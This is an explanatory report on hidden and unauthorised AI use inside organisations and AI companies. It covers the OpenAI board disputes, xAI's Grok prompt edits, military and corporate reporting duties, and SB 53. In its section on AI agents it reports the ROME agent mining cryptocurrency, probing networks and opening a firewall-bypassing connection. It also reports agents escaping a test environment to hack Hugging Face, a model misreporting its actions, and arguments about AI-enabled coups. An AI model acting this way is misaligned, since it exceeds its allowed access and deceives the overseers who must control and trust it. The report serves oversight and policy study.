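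The sources' account of Maven is hard to reconcile with Michael's. He may have received inaccurate information, or he may have been referring only to the classified parts of the platform. The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, some of whom may have had outdated information. Davies could also have granted exemptions, which would have made some of the later use authorised. The disagreement is a reason to check Maven's usage records, but it is not evidence of a cover-up, and nobody has publicly shown that anyone lied.

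The courts had not settled the wider dispute by then, which may have encouraged some people to wait. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports that a judge in California sided with Anthropic on 27 August over broader federal restrictions, but that an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

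The order also left some staff with weaker tools than they could buy for themselves. One official told Vincent that a personal Claude subscription at home could do in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. The official didn't say whether they had used it for government work. If they had, that use may have been shadow AI, and the department's logs would not show it.

### From individual use to organised groups

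When everyone on a team uses banned AI tools, it can look like a conspiracy even if each person acted alone. Suppose each employee independently has a 66% chance of having used a banned tool, the rate in the PagerDuty survey. The chance that all six members of a team have done so is 0.66⁶, or about 8%. A company with 100 such teams would have about eight in which everyone had broken the rule, even if no colleagues had discussed it. The real number is probably higher because people copy their colleagues, but they can do that without agreeing to deceive a manager.

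Colleagues often know about each other's use. In the KPMG study, 63% of employees who use AI had seen or heard of others using it inappropriately. The published results don't show how many of them told a manager, or whether anyone had asked them to keep quiet. Researchers could survey employees on both points, which would be more useful for studying group concealment than another estimate of how many people use chatbots.

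Neither mining case is known to have involved an accomplice. Pentagon staff acted in groups, but the known delays happened during a permitted phase-out or with a senior official's knowledge. None of this evidence shows a team outside the AI companies running a shared AI system and hiding it from its leaders. Such teams may still exist, since surveys of individuals would not identify them.

An organised group would probably leave different traces from an individual. In the KPMG study, 70% of employees who use AI at work used free public tools, which produce no bill and need no shared account. A team that ran its own system would need computing power, shared access and someone to maintain it, just as the Manchester's chiefs needed a treasurer and a password. Its members would also need to agree on what to tell anyone who asked.

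## What is documented inside AI companies

No public case shows a group of staff at a leading AI company falsifying records to hide a system or compute from the company's leaders. The closest evidence concerns a chief executive, individual employees and AI agents. In the best documented disputes, at OpenAI, the chief executive allegedly misinformed his board and an executive who worked under him, whereas at Pellworth a team deceived its superiors.

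The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no such group exists. A company that caught one would have little reason to announce it, and former employees may feel unable to speak about it. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #12*, OpenAI used to make departing staff sign confidentiality agreements that they could not mention, and threatened to take their shares if they refused. Outside reviewers also depend on the companies' cooperation. When METR studied how four AI companies used AI internally in early 2026, it let any of them drop out without a public explanation and remove private information from the published report.

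The cases below all involve AI systems, but only those at ByteDance and in the ROME project clearly involved wasted or diverted compute.

| Case | Who is said to have misinformed or bypassed whom | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | OpenAI's chief executive did not tell the board | Former insiders, through journalists |
| Three GPT-4 features, 2022 | The chief executive told the board that all three had approval | A former director, through journalists |
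| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | The chief executive told the chief technology officer that lawyers had waived a review | Sworn testimony |
| ByteDance's training runs, 2024 | An intern interfered with colleagues' work | The company's statement |
| Grok's instructions, 2025 | Employees bypassed colleagues or a review | The company's statements |
| ROME, reported 2025 | An AI agent used chips without approval | The research team's paper |
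| OpenAI research model, 2026 | An AI model gained internet access | The company's statement |

### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and its main business partner, Microsoft, had a joint safety board that reviewed new models before release. In 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval.

Accounts differ about who was responsible. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. Thezvi, drawing on a Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey, writes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, allowed it. Altman later kept quiet about the breach, which was his own if he allowed the test, or a partner's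 if Microsoft ignored OpenAI's advice.

OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance. An employee took one of them, Tasha McCauley, aside as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the board without mentioning it, according to a New Yorker passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the matter was "kind of completely ignored".

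At least some staff therefore knew about the test, but the directors did not. On the Manchester, too, junior sailors knew before their captain did, but at OpenAI the person who failed to inform his superiors was Altman, the chief executive, so an employee who reported the breach up the chain of command would have been reporting it to him.

The public accounts don't establish whether a written rule required Altman to tell the board about a missed review. Even without one, a board overseeing a company could reasonably expect to hear that the company's partner had tested an unreleased model on the public without approval. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, the test was one of the warning signs that led the board to briefly dismiss Altman in November 2023.

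Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told The New York Times that the tests in India had not used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. Shaw may have been misinformed. His error is less relevant to internal reporting than Altman's silence, because a newspaper, unlike a board, has no right to a company's internal information.

### Three features, one approval

The dispute over three GPT-4 features is closer to a false assurance of approval. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to the model. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the board had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book on OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026) reports Farrow's version,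 in which Toner asked for the documents and found that the most controversial features had not been approved.

Toner asked for evidence of the approval, whereas Captain Moore on the Manchester had relied on Marrero's word. A claim that a committee approved something is unusually easy to check if the committee keeps records and the director can see them.

If Toner's account is right, Altman gave the board a false assurance of approval. Whether it was also a false report depends on what he knew, since he might have confused the three features or assumed that a favourable discussion amounted to approval. IBTimes UK notes that Altman disputes or doesn't remember several of the events in The New Yorker's investigation, but doesn't say whether this is one of them.

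Toner had already made a broader accusation on a podcast in May 2024. She said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions", which made it almost impossible for directors to judge how well those processes worked. According to Meyer (2024), in *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud*, OpenAI replied that it was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject, and cited an independent review which had concluded that the board did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety or security.

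That conclusion doesn't contradict Toner. A board can dismiss a chief executive for giving it wrong information about safety reviews without believing that any product is dangerous. The review is also in dispute. According to thezvi's account of The New Yorker's investigation, it produced no published report, and new directors received oral briefings. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received one, but a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Thezvi calls the review mostly fake, which goes further than the quoted evidence. Without a written report, though, outsiders can't check whether the reviewers looked into the three features.

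### Murati's testimony

Only one of the three OpenAI allegations has a public sworn account from a participant. That allegation came out in a lawsuit about something else. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued the company, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, claiming they had betrayed its charitable purpose. On 6 May 2026 the court in Oakland, California, played recorded testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024.

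Altman told Murati that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that when a lawyer asked Murati whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no".

Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026) reports that Murati went at the time to Jason Kwon, then the company's head of legal affairs, and confirmed that he and Altman were not saying the same thing. Earlier reporting by the Wall Street Journal identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. According to Windows Central's summary of that reporting, *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, OpenAI's lead lawyer denied giving the advice. The two accounts agree, but they may not be independent, since thezvi suspects that Murati was a source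 for the newspaper.

The testimony is good evidence that Altman made a claim to Murati that the head of legal affairs did not support. It is weaker evidence that Altman knew the claim was false, because Murati could describe what each man told her but not what Altman believed. He might have misunderstood an earlier conversation with a lawyer. Thezvi, who is otherwise very critical of Altman, thinks the decision to skip the review was "not crazy" but objects to the claim about the lawyers. That claim is what matters for the question of false assurance, even if a review would have found nothing wrong.

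An assurance from a senior person spreads easily among the staff least able to test it. A chief technology officer can phone the head of legal affairs to check what the chief executive said, but an engineer three levels down probably wouldn't, and would have no obvious reason to doubt it. The Manchester's chiefs were in a similar position if Marrero did tell them that the captain had approved the network.

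Murati's motives seem mixed. She now runs an AI company that competes with OpenAI. But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors to explain his dismissal more fully, because she feared that OpenAI would fall apart. She also testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite.

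Another witness, Ilya Sutskever, had made similar complaints in a 2023 memo. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He assembled about 70 pages of material, much of it from the company's internal messages, and sent it to fellow directors in disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman. He later backed Altman's return, and testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

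### Altman's answers and the verdict

Altman rejected the accusations of dishonesty when he testified on 12 May. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). According to KTVU's *Live updates*, he said he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings". When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people he did business with, he replied, "I do not think so." He accepted that trust between him and the directors had broken down.

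OpenAI's lawyers also called Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher who joined its board in August 2024. He testified that, in his experience, the company had not put profit above safety. His evidence bears little on the earlier disputes, because he wasn't on the board when they happened.

On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

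The jury found that Musk had missed the deadline for his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. It did not decide whether Altman had misled Murati about the lawyers or misled the directors about the three features. It could have reached the same verdict whether or not it believed Murati's testimony. The verdict therefore neither proves that Altman told the truth nor makes the testimony a court finding that he lied.

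### Changes to Grok's instructions

xAI, Musk's AI company, says employees acted without approval in two incidents involving the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. A system prompt is the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot before any user types a question.

In February 2025, users who asked Grok to reveal its instructions found one to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. xAI reversed the change.

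On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had altered Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day to make it give a particular answer on a political subject. According to the company, the change broke its policies and bypassed the normal code review. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, to add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and to set up a team to monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

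These changes count as unauthorised use if xAI's account is right, but there is no public evidence that a group was involved, that anyone falsely denied the changes to the company's leaders, or that anyone falsified a record. The changes were also hard to keep secret because millions of people could see Grok's answers, and in May users noticed the problem within hours. Far fewer people could have noticed a change to a model that only a few employees used.

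The claim that nobody had approved the changes comes only from xAI, which had an obvious interest in presenting them as the work of individuals. It did not name the person responsible for the May change or publish a record of the edit. Without a log showing who made the change and whether anyone senior had asked for it, outsiders can't rule out that someone in authority wanted the change and disowned it when it caused embarrassment.

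### The intern at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with the training of AI models. It confirmed this in October, after rumours spread online. The company said he had maliciously disrupted a research project in its advertising technology division, but its commercial products and main language models were unaffected. It said claims that he had disrupted more than 8,000 chips and caused millions of dollars in losses were seriously exaggerated. In November it sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. He reportedly denied responsibility and blamed someone else.

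The ByteDance case is closer to sabotage than to unauthorised use. The intern allegedly wasted compute that his colleagues had permission to use, and did not run a hidden system of his own. Still, someone who can secretly alter a training run could probably also start a small one. The company described a single offender and has not suggested that other staff covered for him.

### AI agents as the unauthorised users

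The clearest published example of an AI agent using compute without approval is ROME, which mined cryptocurrency during its training. Researchers in teams linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, built ROME and described the incident in their paper *Let It Flow*.

The researchers discovered the agent's activity because the firewall on Alibaba's cloud service reported a burst of security violations from their training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The researchers then compared the alert times with records of the agent's actions and found that the alerts coincided with periods when it was using its tools and running code.

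Without being asked, the agent had also opened a connection from a cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let traffic bypass the firewall. The researchers attributed the behaviour to reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries many actions and learns from rewards. The mining also raised the team's costs.

To discover the cause, the researchers needed both the firewall's alerts, which showed that something was wrong, and the training records, which identified the program responsible. They initially misread the alerts, but without them they might never have searched the training records. They published the cause once they understood it, but their account gives few details of how much compute the agent took.

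OpenAI had a different kind of incident in September 2026, when a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now runs its most advanced training without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that twenty House Democrats later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, after the company had dismissed three safety researchers. They also asked him to keep the model pause in place until independent oversight existed, although by OpenAI's dates the September pause had already ended.

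Hindustan Times' *'Never resist correction, shutdown'* (2026) connects a draft code of conduct for Microsoft's AI with an earlier incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR judged small rogue deployments plausible at the four companies it studied, but added in May 2026 that agents could not have made them highly robust.

Agents can also misreport their actions to users. OpenAI cancelled the release of a model after tests found that it could exceed a user's instructions and then describe its actions inaccurately, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). An engineer who relies on an agent's summary of its overnight work may unknowingly pass its errors on to her manager.

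### Could secret use give a small group power?

Hidden use of an ordinary chatbot mostly puts data and work at risk. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that hidden use of much more capable systems could let a few people take control of a company, or even a country.

The paper starts from the premise that people who seize power have always needed help. A general attempting a coup needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and any of them may refuse or warn others. If AI systems could do this work as well as people, a leader would need far fewer human helpers. The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a system that others then use in good faith. Or a small group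 could keep for itself AI systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as planning, hacking and designing weapons.

To see why access to compute matters, suppose a hypothetical company owns 500,000 chips, each able to run ten copies of an AI model. A group that secretly diverted 1% of the chips could run 50,000 copies day and night, far more than the number of people it could recruit without someone disclosing the secret. The group would also need few human members. If each member has a 3% chance of disclosing the secret in any month, as in the earlier example, two people have about a 48% chance of keeping it for a year, compared with 0.2% for seventeen.

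Stix and colleagues, writing for Apollo Research, worry that a company could use AI to speed up its own AI research, and that its systems could improve rapidly while outsiders saw little of the progress. The company might then gain great economic power, or a group within it might gain political power, before governments understood what had changed. Product releases normally give the public some idea of what a company can do, but a company that kept its best systems for internal use would give no such signal.

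One objection to Davidson and colleagues' argument is that skilled AI workers don't automatically give anyone control over soldiers, factories or courts. Fifty thousand copies of a model could write software or plan a campaign, but someone would still have to carry out the plan in the physical world, where opponents could resist. The argument is stronger for a future in which armies and governments depend heavily on AI. The danger then comes partly from decisions made outside AI companies, such as whether a military lets one supplier's systems control its weapons.

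Competition may also limit the danger, because a group that secretly controls one company's model has no great advantage if other companies have models of similar ability. This holds only while the companies remain close. If AI speeds up AI research, as Stix and colleagues suppose, a small lead could grow, and rivals might not know how far behind they were.

An AI system might refuse to help, or tell someone what its users were planning. But the people best placed to misuse an internal model may be able to retrain it or run a version without the usual safeguards. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful systems with several independent groups, which would make it harder for one group to monopolise them but would also give more people the chance to misuse them or leak them to criminals.

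The argument remains a forecast, and none of the documented incidents involved an attempt to seize power. ROME's agent mined cryptocurrency, and the disputed approvals at OpenAI concerned products the company wanted to sell. The OpenAI disputes are still relevant because Davidson and colleagues are especially worried about people at the top of a company. A chief executive who wanted to use AI systems secretly might not need to hide that use from his staff. He could tell them that the lawyers or the board had approved it, and most of them would have no way to check.

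## Duties to report in the armed forces and in AI companies

A US sailor who sees a shipmate commit an offence must report it and can face a court-martial for saying nothing. OpenAI asks its staff to report a colleague who misuses the company's computers, but its published policy sets no penalty for failing to report. The military rule may be a weaker model for AI companies than it looks, because it was in force on the USS Manchester throughout the four months in which the chiefs hid their network.

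### Military law on silence and lying

Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces, makes it a crime for service members to disobey a lawful order or regulation, or to be derelict in their duties. Commanders can put almost any rule into an order, so Article 92 covers conduct that would at most be a disciplinary matter in a company. Where a regulation requires a report, prosecutors can charge a failure to make one as disobedience or dereliction. One accusation against Grisel Marrero, the Manchester's command senior chief, was that she wilfully kept a sailor's note about the network from the captain.

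Under Article 107, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *False Official Statements; False Swearing*, a service member commits an offence by signing an official document or making an official statement that they know is false, with intent to deceive. Jordan UCMJ Law's *UCMJ Article 107*, a defence firm's guide, lists travel vouchers and unit readiness reports among the documents covered, and gives the maximum penalty as a dishonourable discharge and five years' confinement. The Army captain who knowingly overstated how many of his vehicles were ready may therefore have committed a serious crime.

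Article 131b, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 931b. Art. 131b. Obstructing justice*, covers attempts to obstruct justice, but only if the offender had reason to believe that someone faced, or would face, criminal or disciplinary proceedings. Marrero altered the network's usage charts after the captain had found out about the dish, when proceedings were clearly likely. Her renaming of the network months earlier, when nobody was under investigation, would have been harder to charge under this article. The maximum sentence was five years' confinement for offences committed before 27 December 2023, according to the law firm Gonzalez & Waddington. Military courts have used sentencing categories for later offences.

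A separate offence covers people who hide someone else's serious crime. According to Bilecki Law Group's *UCMJ Article 131*, the maximum penalty is three years' confinement, and prosecutors must prove that a person who knew of the crime both wrongfully concealed it and failed to report it as soon as possible. Someone who only kept quiet would not normally meet the concealment condition, so the Navy uses a different rule to punish silence alone.

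### The Navy's duty to report and its exemption

Article 1137 of the Navy's regulations requires everyone in the naval service to report any offence under military law that they observe, as soon as possible, to a superior authority. But it exempts people who are "themselves already criminally involved" when they first observe the offence. The United States Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces quotes the full text in *United States v. Serianne* (2010).

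The Navy had added this exemption by 1990. CounselStack's *United States v. Tyson* quotes a 1973 version of the rule that required everyone to report every offence they observed. The exemption helps to keep the rule constitutional, because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to incriminate themselves. In 1994 a lower military court upheld Article 1137 because people already involved in an offence did not have to report it.

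An opinion by the military judge DeCicco shows how courts apply the rule. A man knew that two others had tried to steal money from cash machines, and knew about the theft of a car, but reported neither. Before accepting his guilty plea, the trial judge explained that the man had no duty to report offences in which he was criminally involved. The man said he had taken no part in the thefts and had never shared the thieves' purpose, so he had a duty to report them and was guilty of failing to do so.

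The exemption also limited what the Navy could require sailors to report about themselves. In February 2009 police arrested David Serianne, a Navy chief, for drunk driving. A Navy instruction required him to tell his commanding officer about the arrest, but he didn't. The court ruled that prosecutors could not charge him with dereliction, because the instruction conflicted with Article 1137, which ranked above it.

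The Navy changed its rules within months. The new rules, as the same court explains in *United States v. Castillo* (2015), require sailors to report that they were arrested but not what led to the arrest. A commander can punish a sailor for failing to report, but can punish the underlying offence only on evidence obtained independently of the sailor's report. Nancy Castillo did not report her arrest for drunk driving in 2012. Her command found out when a supervisor, visiting a courthouse on other business, noticed her name on the list of cases. The court upheld her conviction for failing to report. For this and other offences, she received a bad-conduct discharge, a $5,000 fine and a reduction to the lowest enlisted rank.

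On the Manchester, Article 1137 applied most clearly to the two chiefs who knew about the network but did not pay for it. Chiefs who had helped to buy it were already involved, so the rule did not require them to report it. The rule applied less obviously to a chief who learned of the network in April and started paying in June. It exempts only people who were already involved when the offence first came to their attention, so on its wording this chief had a duty to report in April, and joining later did not remove that duty.

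Junior sailors had only a limited duty to report, because a strange network name on a phone is a reason for suspicion but doesn't amount to observing an offence. The exemption excuses only silence, so a chief who was already paying for the network had no duty under Article 1137 to report it, but still broke the law by telling an officer that it didn't exist.

The duty to report sometimes extends to civilians. PolicyRisk's *Failure to Report Violation* explains that officers and civilian teachers at the US Naval Academy must immediately tell the head of the academy if they learn of hazing or of a student breaking academy rules. Officers who fail to report can be dismissed from the Navy by a court-martial, whereas civilian teachers can only lose their jobs. A company could also fire employees who fail to report, but it could not court-martial them.

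### Inspectors general and the whistleblower statute

US law also protects service members who report misconduct. Under section 1034 of Title 10 of the US Code, no one may stop a service member from lawfully communicating with a member of Congress or an inspector general, an official who investigates complaints and inspects units. Since 1988 the section has also prohibited reprisals, such as a bad appraisal or a lost promotion, and it now protects reports to the service member's own chain of command. It covers reports of breaches of law or regulation and gross waste of funds, among other subjects, so it would protect most service members who reported a hidden AI system.

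Inspectors general vary in their independence. The Defense Department's inspector general is a civilian whom the president appoints with the Senate's approval, but an inspector inside a unit may work for the commander under suspicion. Lonnie Franks, the sergeant who exposed the false bombing reports in 1972, had this problem with his wing's inspector general. The statute did not ban reprisals then. A sergeant in his position today would have more protection, though he would still have to prove that any later career setback was a reprisal.

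### What OpenAI asks of its staff

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. OpenAI asks them to raise possible misconduct and elsewhere, more strongly, "expects" them to report conduct that might violate its rules. Neither statement comes with a penalty for failing to report. Managers are also responsible for passing concerns on promptly. The company's employee handbooks may go further.

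OpenAI defines misconduct broadly to include using the company's resources for personal purposes, bypassing access controls, and intentionally violating its policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI. Someone who mined cryptocurrency on OpenAI's chips would clearly be committing misconduct. A team that used an unapproved model for company work would not be using resources for personal purposes, but would probably be violating a safety policy.

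The same event could also count as an "AI safety concern", which OpenAI handles separately. Its examples include failures to comply with its Preparedness Framework and gaps in the process for launching a model. Suppose Pellworth, the invented company whose data team secretly runs an unreleased model called K4, adopted OpenAI's policy. An engineer who reported the team for misconduct could expect an acknowledgement within two business days. An investigator would then collect documents, interview those involved and decide whether anyone had broken a rule. The engineer would normally get an update within 30 days.

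If the engineer described the problem as a safety concern instead, the compliance team would consult experts and consider whether the right people were making the decision with enough information. It could refer the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI states that this process is "not considered a formal investigation". That is sensible when researchers disagree about how dangerous a model is, because there may be no wrongdoer to find. But if a team has run a model without approval, somebody has to establish who ran it, who knew and whether anyone lied. The policy does not specify when a safety concern would become a misconduct case, so the result could depend on how the engineer worded the report.

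OpenAI's policy does not protect people who raise concerns they know to be false, but it has no specific rule about lying to an investigator. It mentions attempts to conceal wrongdoing only in an appendix on Irish law.

*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is a review by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports staff at AI companies. AIWI considers OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company has published. OpenAI had at least partly adopted 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, though the company said it was already revising the policy when it received them. AIWI found that the policy gives people who disagree with an outcome no way to appeal, and has no separate process for complaints about senior leaders. It warned that promises against retaliation may not be legally enforceable beyond what the law already requires, because most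 US technology workers have contracts that let the employer dismiss them at will.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the ratings

Fewer details are public about other companies. In late 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company to publish a whistleblowing policy. According to AIWI, the policy concerns failures to comply with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Those rules could cover an unapproved deployment but are unlikely to address cryptocurrency mining. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by late January 2026.

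In late 2025, before OpenAI's revision, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, scored eight companies' whistleblowing systems out of 10. Google got 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0, and none of the three Chinese companies scored above 0.5. Google came first despite scoring only 2 for making its policy accessible. The top three scored between 7 and 9 for rules specific to AI safety, but between 1 and 3 for how they investigate reports. No company got any points for allowing appeals or for checking, in the year after an investigation, whether the whistleblower had suffered retaliation.

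The institute's criteria measure how well a company treats people who choose to report, but not whether staff have to report or what happens to those who stay silent. A company could therefore score 10 even if its employees could say nothing about a hidden system without breaking any rule.

Companies have reason to be cautious about encouraging disclosure. Transformer notes that executives fear staff could leak trade secrets and call it whistleblowing, and The Information reports that AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have used the same argument to lobby against laws containing whistleblower protections. This fear applies more to leaks to journalists than to reports within a company. Transformer also reports, from its writer's work with many whistleblowers, that almost all of them had tried an official channel before going to the press.

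### SB 53, the EU code and the RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires companies rather than individual employees to report. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10²⁶ calculations, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI companies' staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). "Large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have additional obligations. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to be covered, and only OpenAI as large. More companies may have qualified since.

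A covered developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to report an incident.

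SB 53 also requires a large developer to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The state's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, run by Cal OES, links to a confidential portal for these summaries and for incident reports, which members of the public can also submit. But a company can assess only the uses it knows about. If Pellworth were a large developer, its executives could honestly send the state a summary that omitted K4.

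SB 53 gives special protection to staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law. A large developer must give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on what it is doing about their report, and must tell its board about these reports every quarter. AIWI found no promise of monthly updates or quarterly board reports in OpenAI's policy, although the company may provide them in practice.

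LawAI identifies several weaknesses. It isn't clear which employees qualify for this special protection, and contractors are not covered, though AI companies often use them to test models. Nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. An employee who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause may use the channel yet have no legal protection if the company identifies them. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for one with over $500 million in revenue, so the greater deterrent is probably a lawsuit by the employee.

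The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies one way to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, while Meta has declined and must show that it complies by other means. Signatories must report serious incidents to the European AI Office, within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. They must also protect their models against insiders and tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2026, and the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

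New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to SB 53, but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident and requires more detailed safety frameworks.

### Is misuse of compute reportable?

None of these laws requires a company to tell the authorities every time someone misuses its chips. SB 53's critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They also include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, counts only if harm follows. Kodama and Chen's guide mentions death and injury as such harm, while LawAI's also includes damage to or loss of property. Even under LawAI's wording, it is unclear whether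 wasted chip-hours would qualify.

| Rule | An employee mines cryptocurrency on company chips | A team runs an unapproved model for company work |
|---|---|---|
| Navy Regulations, if the people involved were sailors | Yes, as theft or a breach of orders | Yes, if an order or regulation forbids it |
| OpenAI's policy | Yes, as misconduct | Probably, as misconduct, a safety concern or both |
| SB 53, company's report to the state | No | Only if it leads to a critical safety incident |
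| California's protection for staff who report | Probably, because theft is illegal | Yes, if they reasonably believe it breaks SB 53, for example by breaching a large developer's published framework |
| EU code, company's report to the AI Office | No, unless it causes a serious incident | No, unless it causes a serious incident |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably not | Probably not, without serious harm |

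The published framework is the most promising basis for reporting a hidden deployment in California. If a large developer's framework requires a safety review before internal use, a team that skips the review may put the company in breach of SB 53. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe the company is in breach could report it to the state and would be protected from retaliation. This gives a company some reason to keep its framework vague, since a specific promise is easier to break.

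SB 53 also treats deception by AI systems more strictly than deception by people. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. There is no equivalent duty to report employees who do the same. Pellworth might therefore have to tell the state if an AI agent falsified its own logs, but would not have to report the data team's leader for relabelling the K4 runs as "regression tests".

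California can also use older laws. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in earlier weeks that its agents had got out and were misusing other organisations' resources. A duty to report would help only with signs that somebody noticed. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab faces this challenge and that it had strengthened its safeguards since the incident, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

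### The Navy, OpenAI and California compared

| Point | US Navy | OpenAI's policy | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Everyone in the service, unless already criminally involved | OpenAI asks everyone who works for it | The company |
| What | Offences under military law that they observe | Possible misconduct, and safety concerns that discussion has not resolved | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use |
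| To whom | A superior authority | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or an anonymous line | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
| How fast | As soon as possible | In a timely way, with no deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger, and usually every three months for summaries |
| Penalty for silence | Court-martial under Article 92 | None stated | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
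| Penalty for lying | Up to five years' confinement and a dishonourable discharge | Loss of protection for knowingly false reports | Up to $1 million for a large developer's materially false statements about catastrophic risk |
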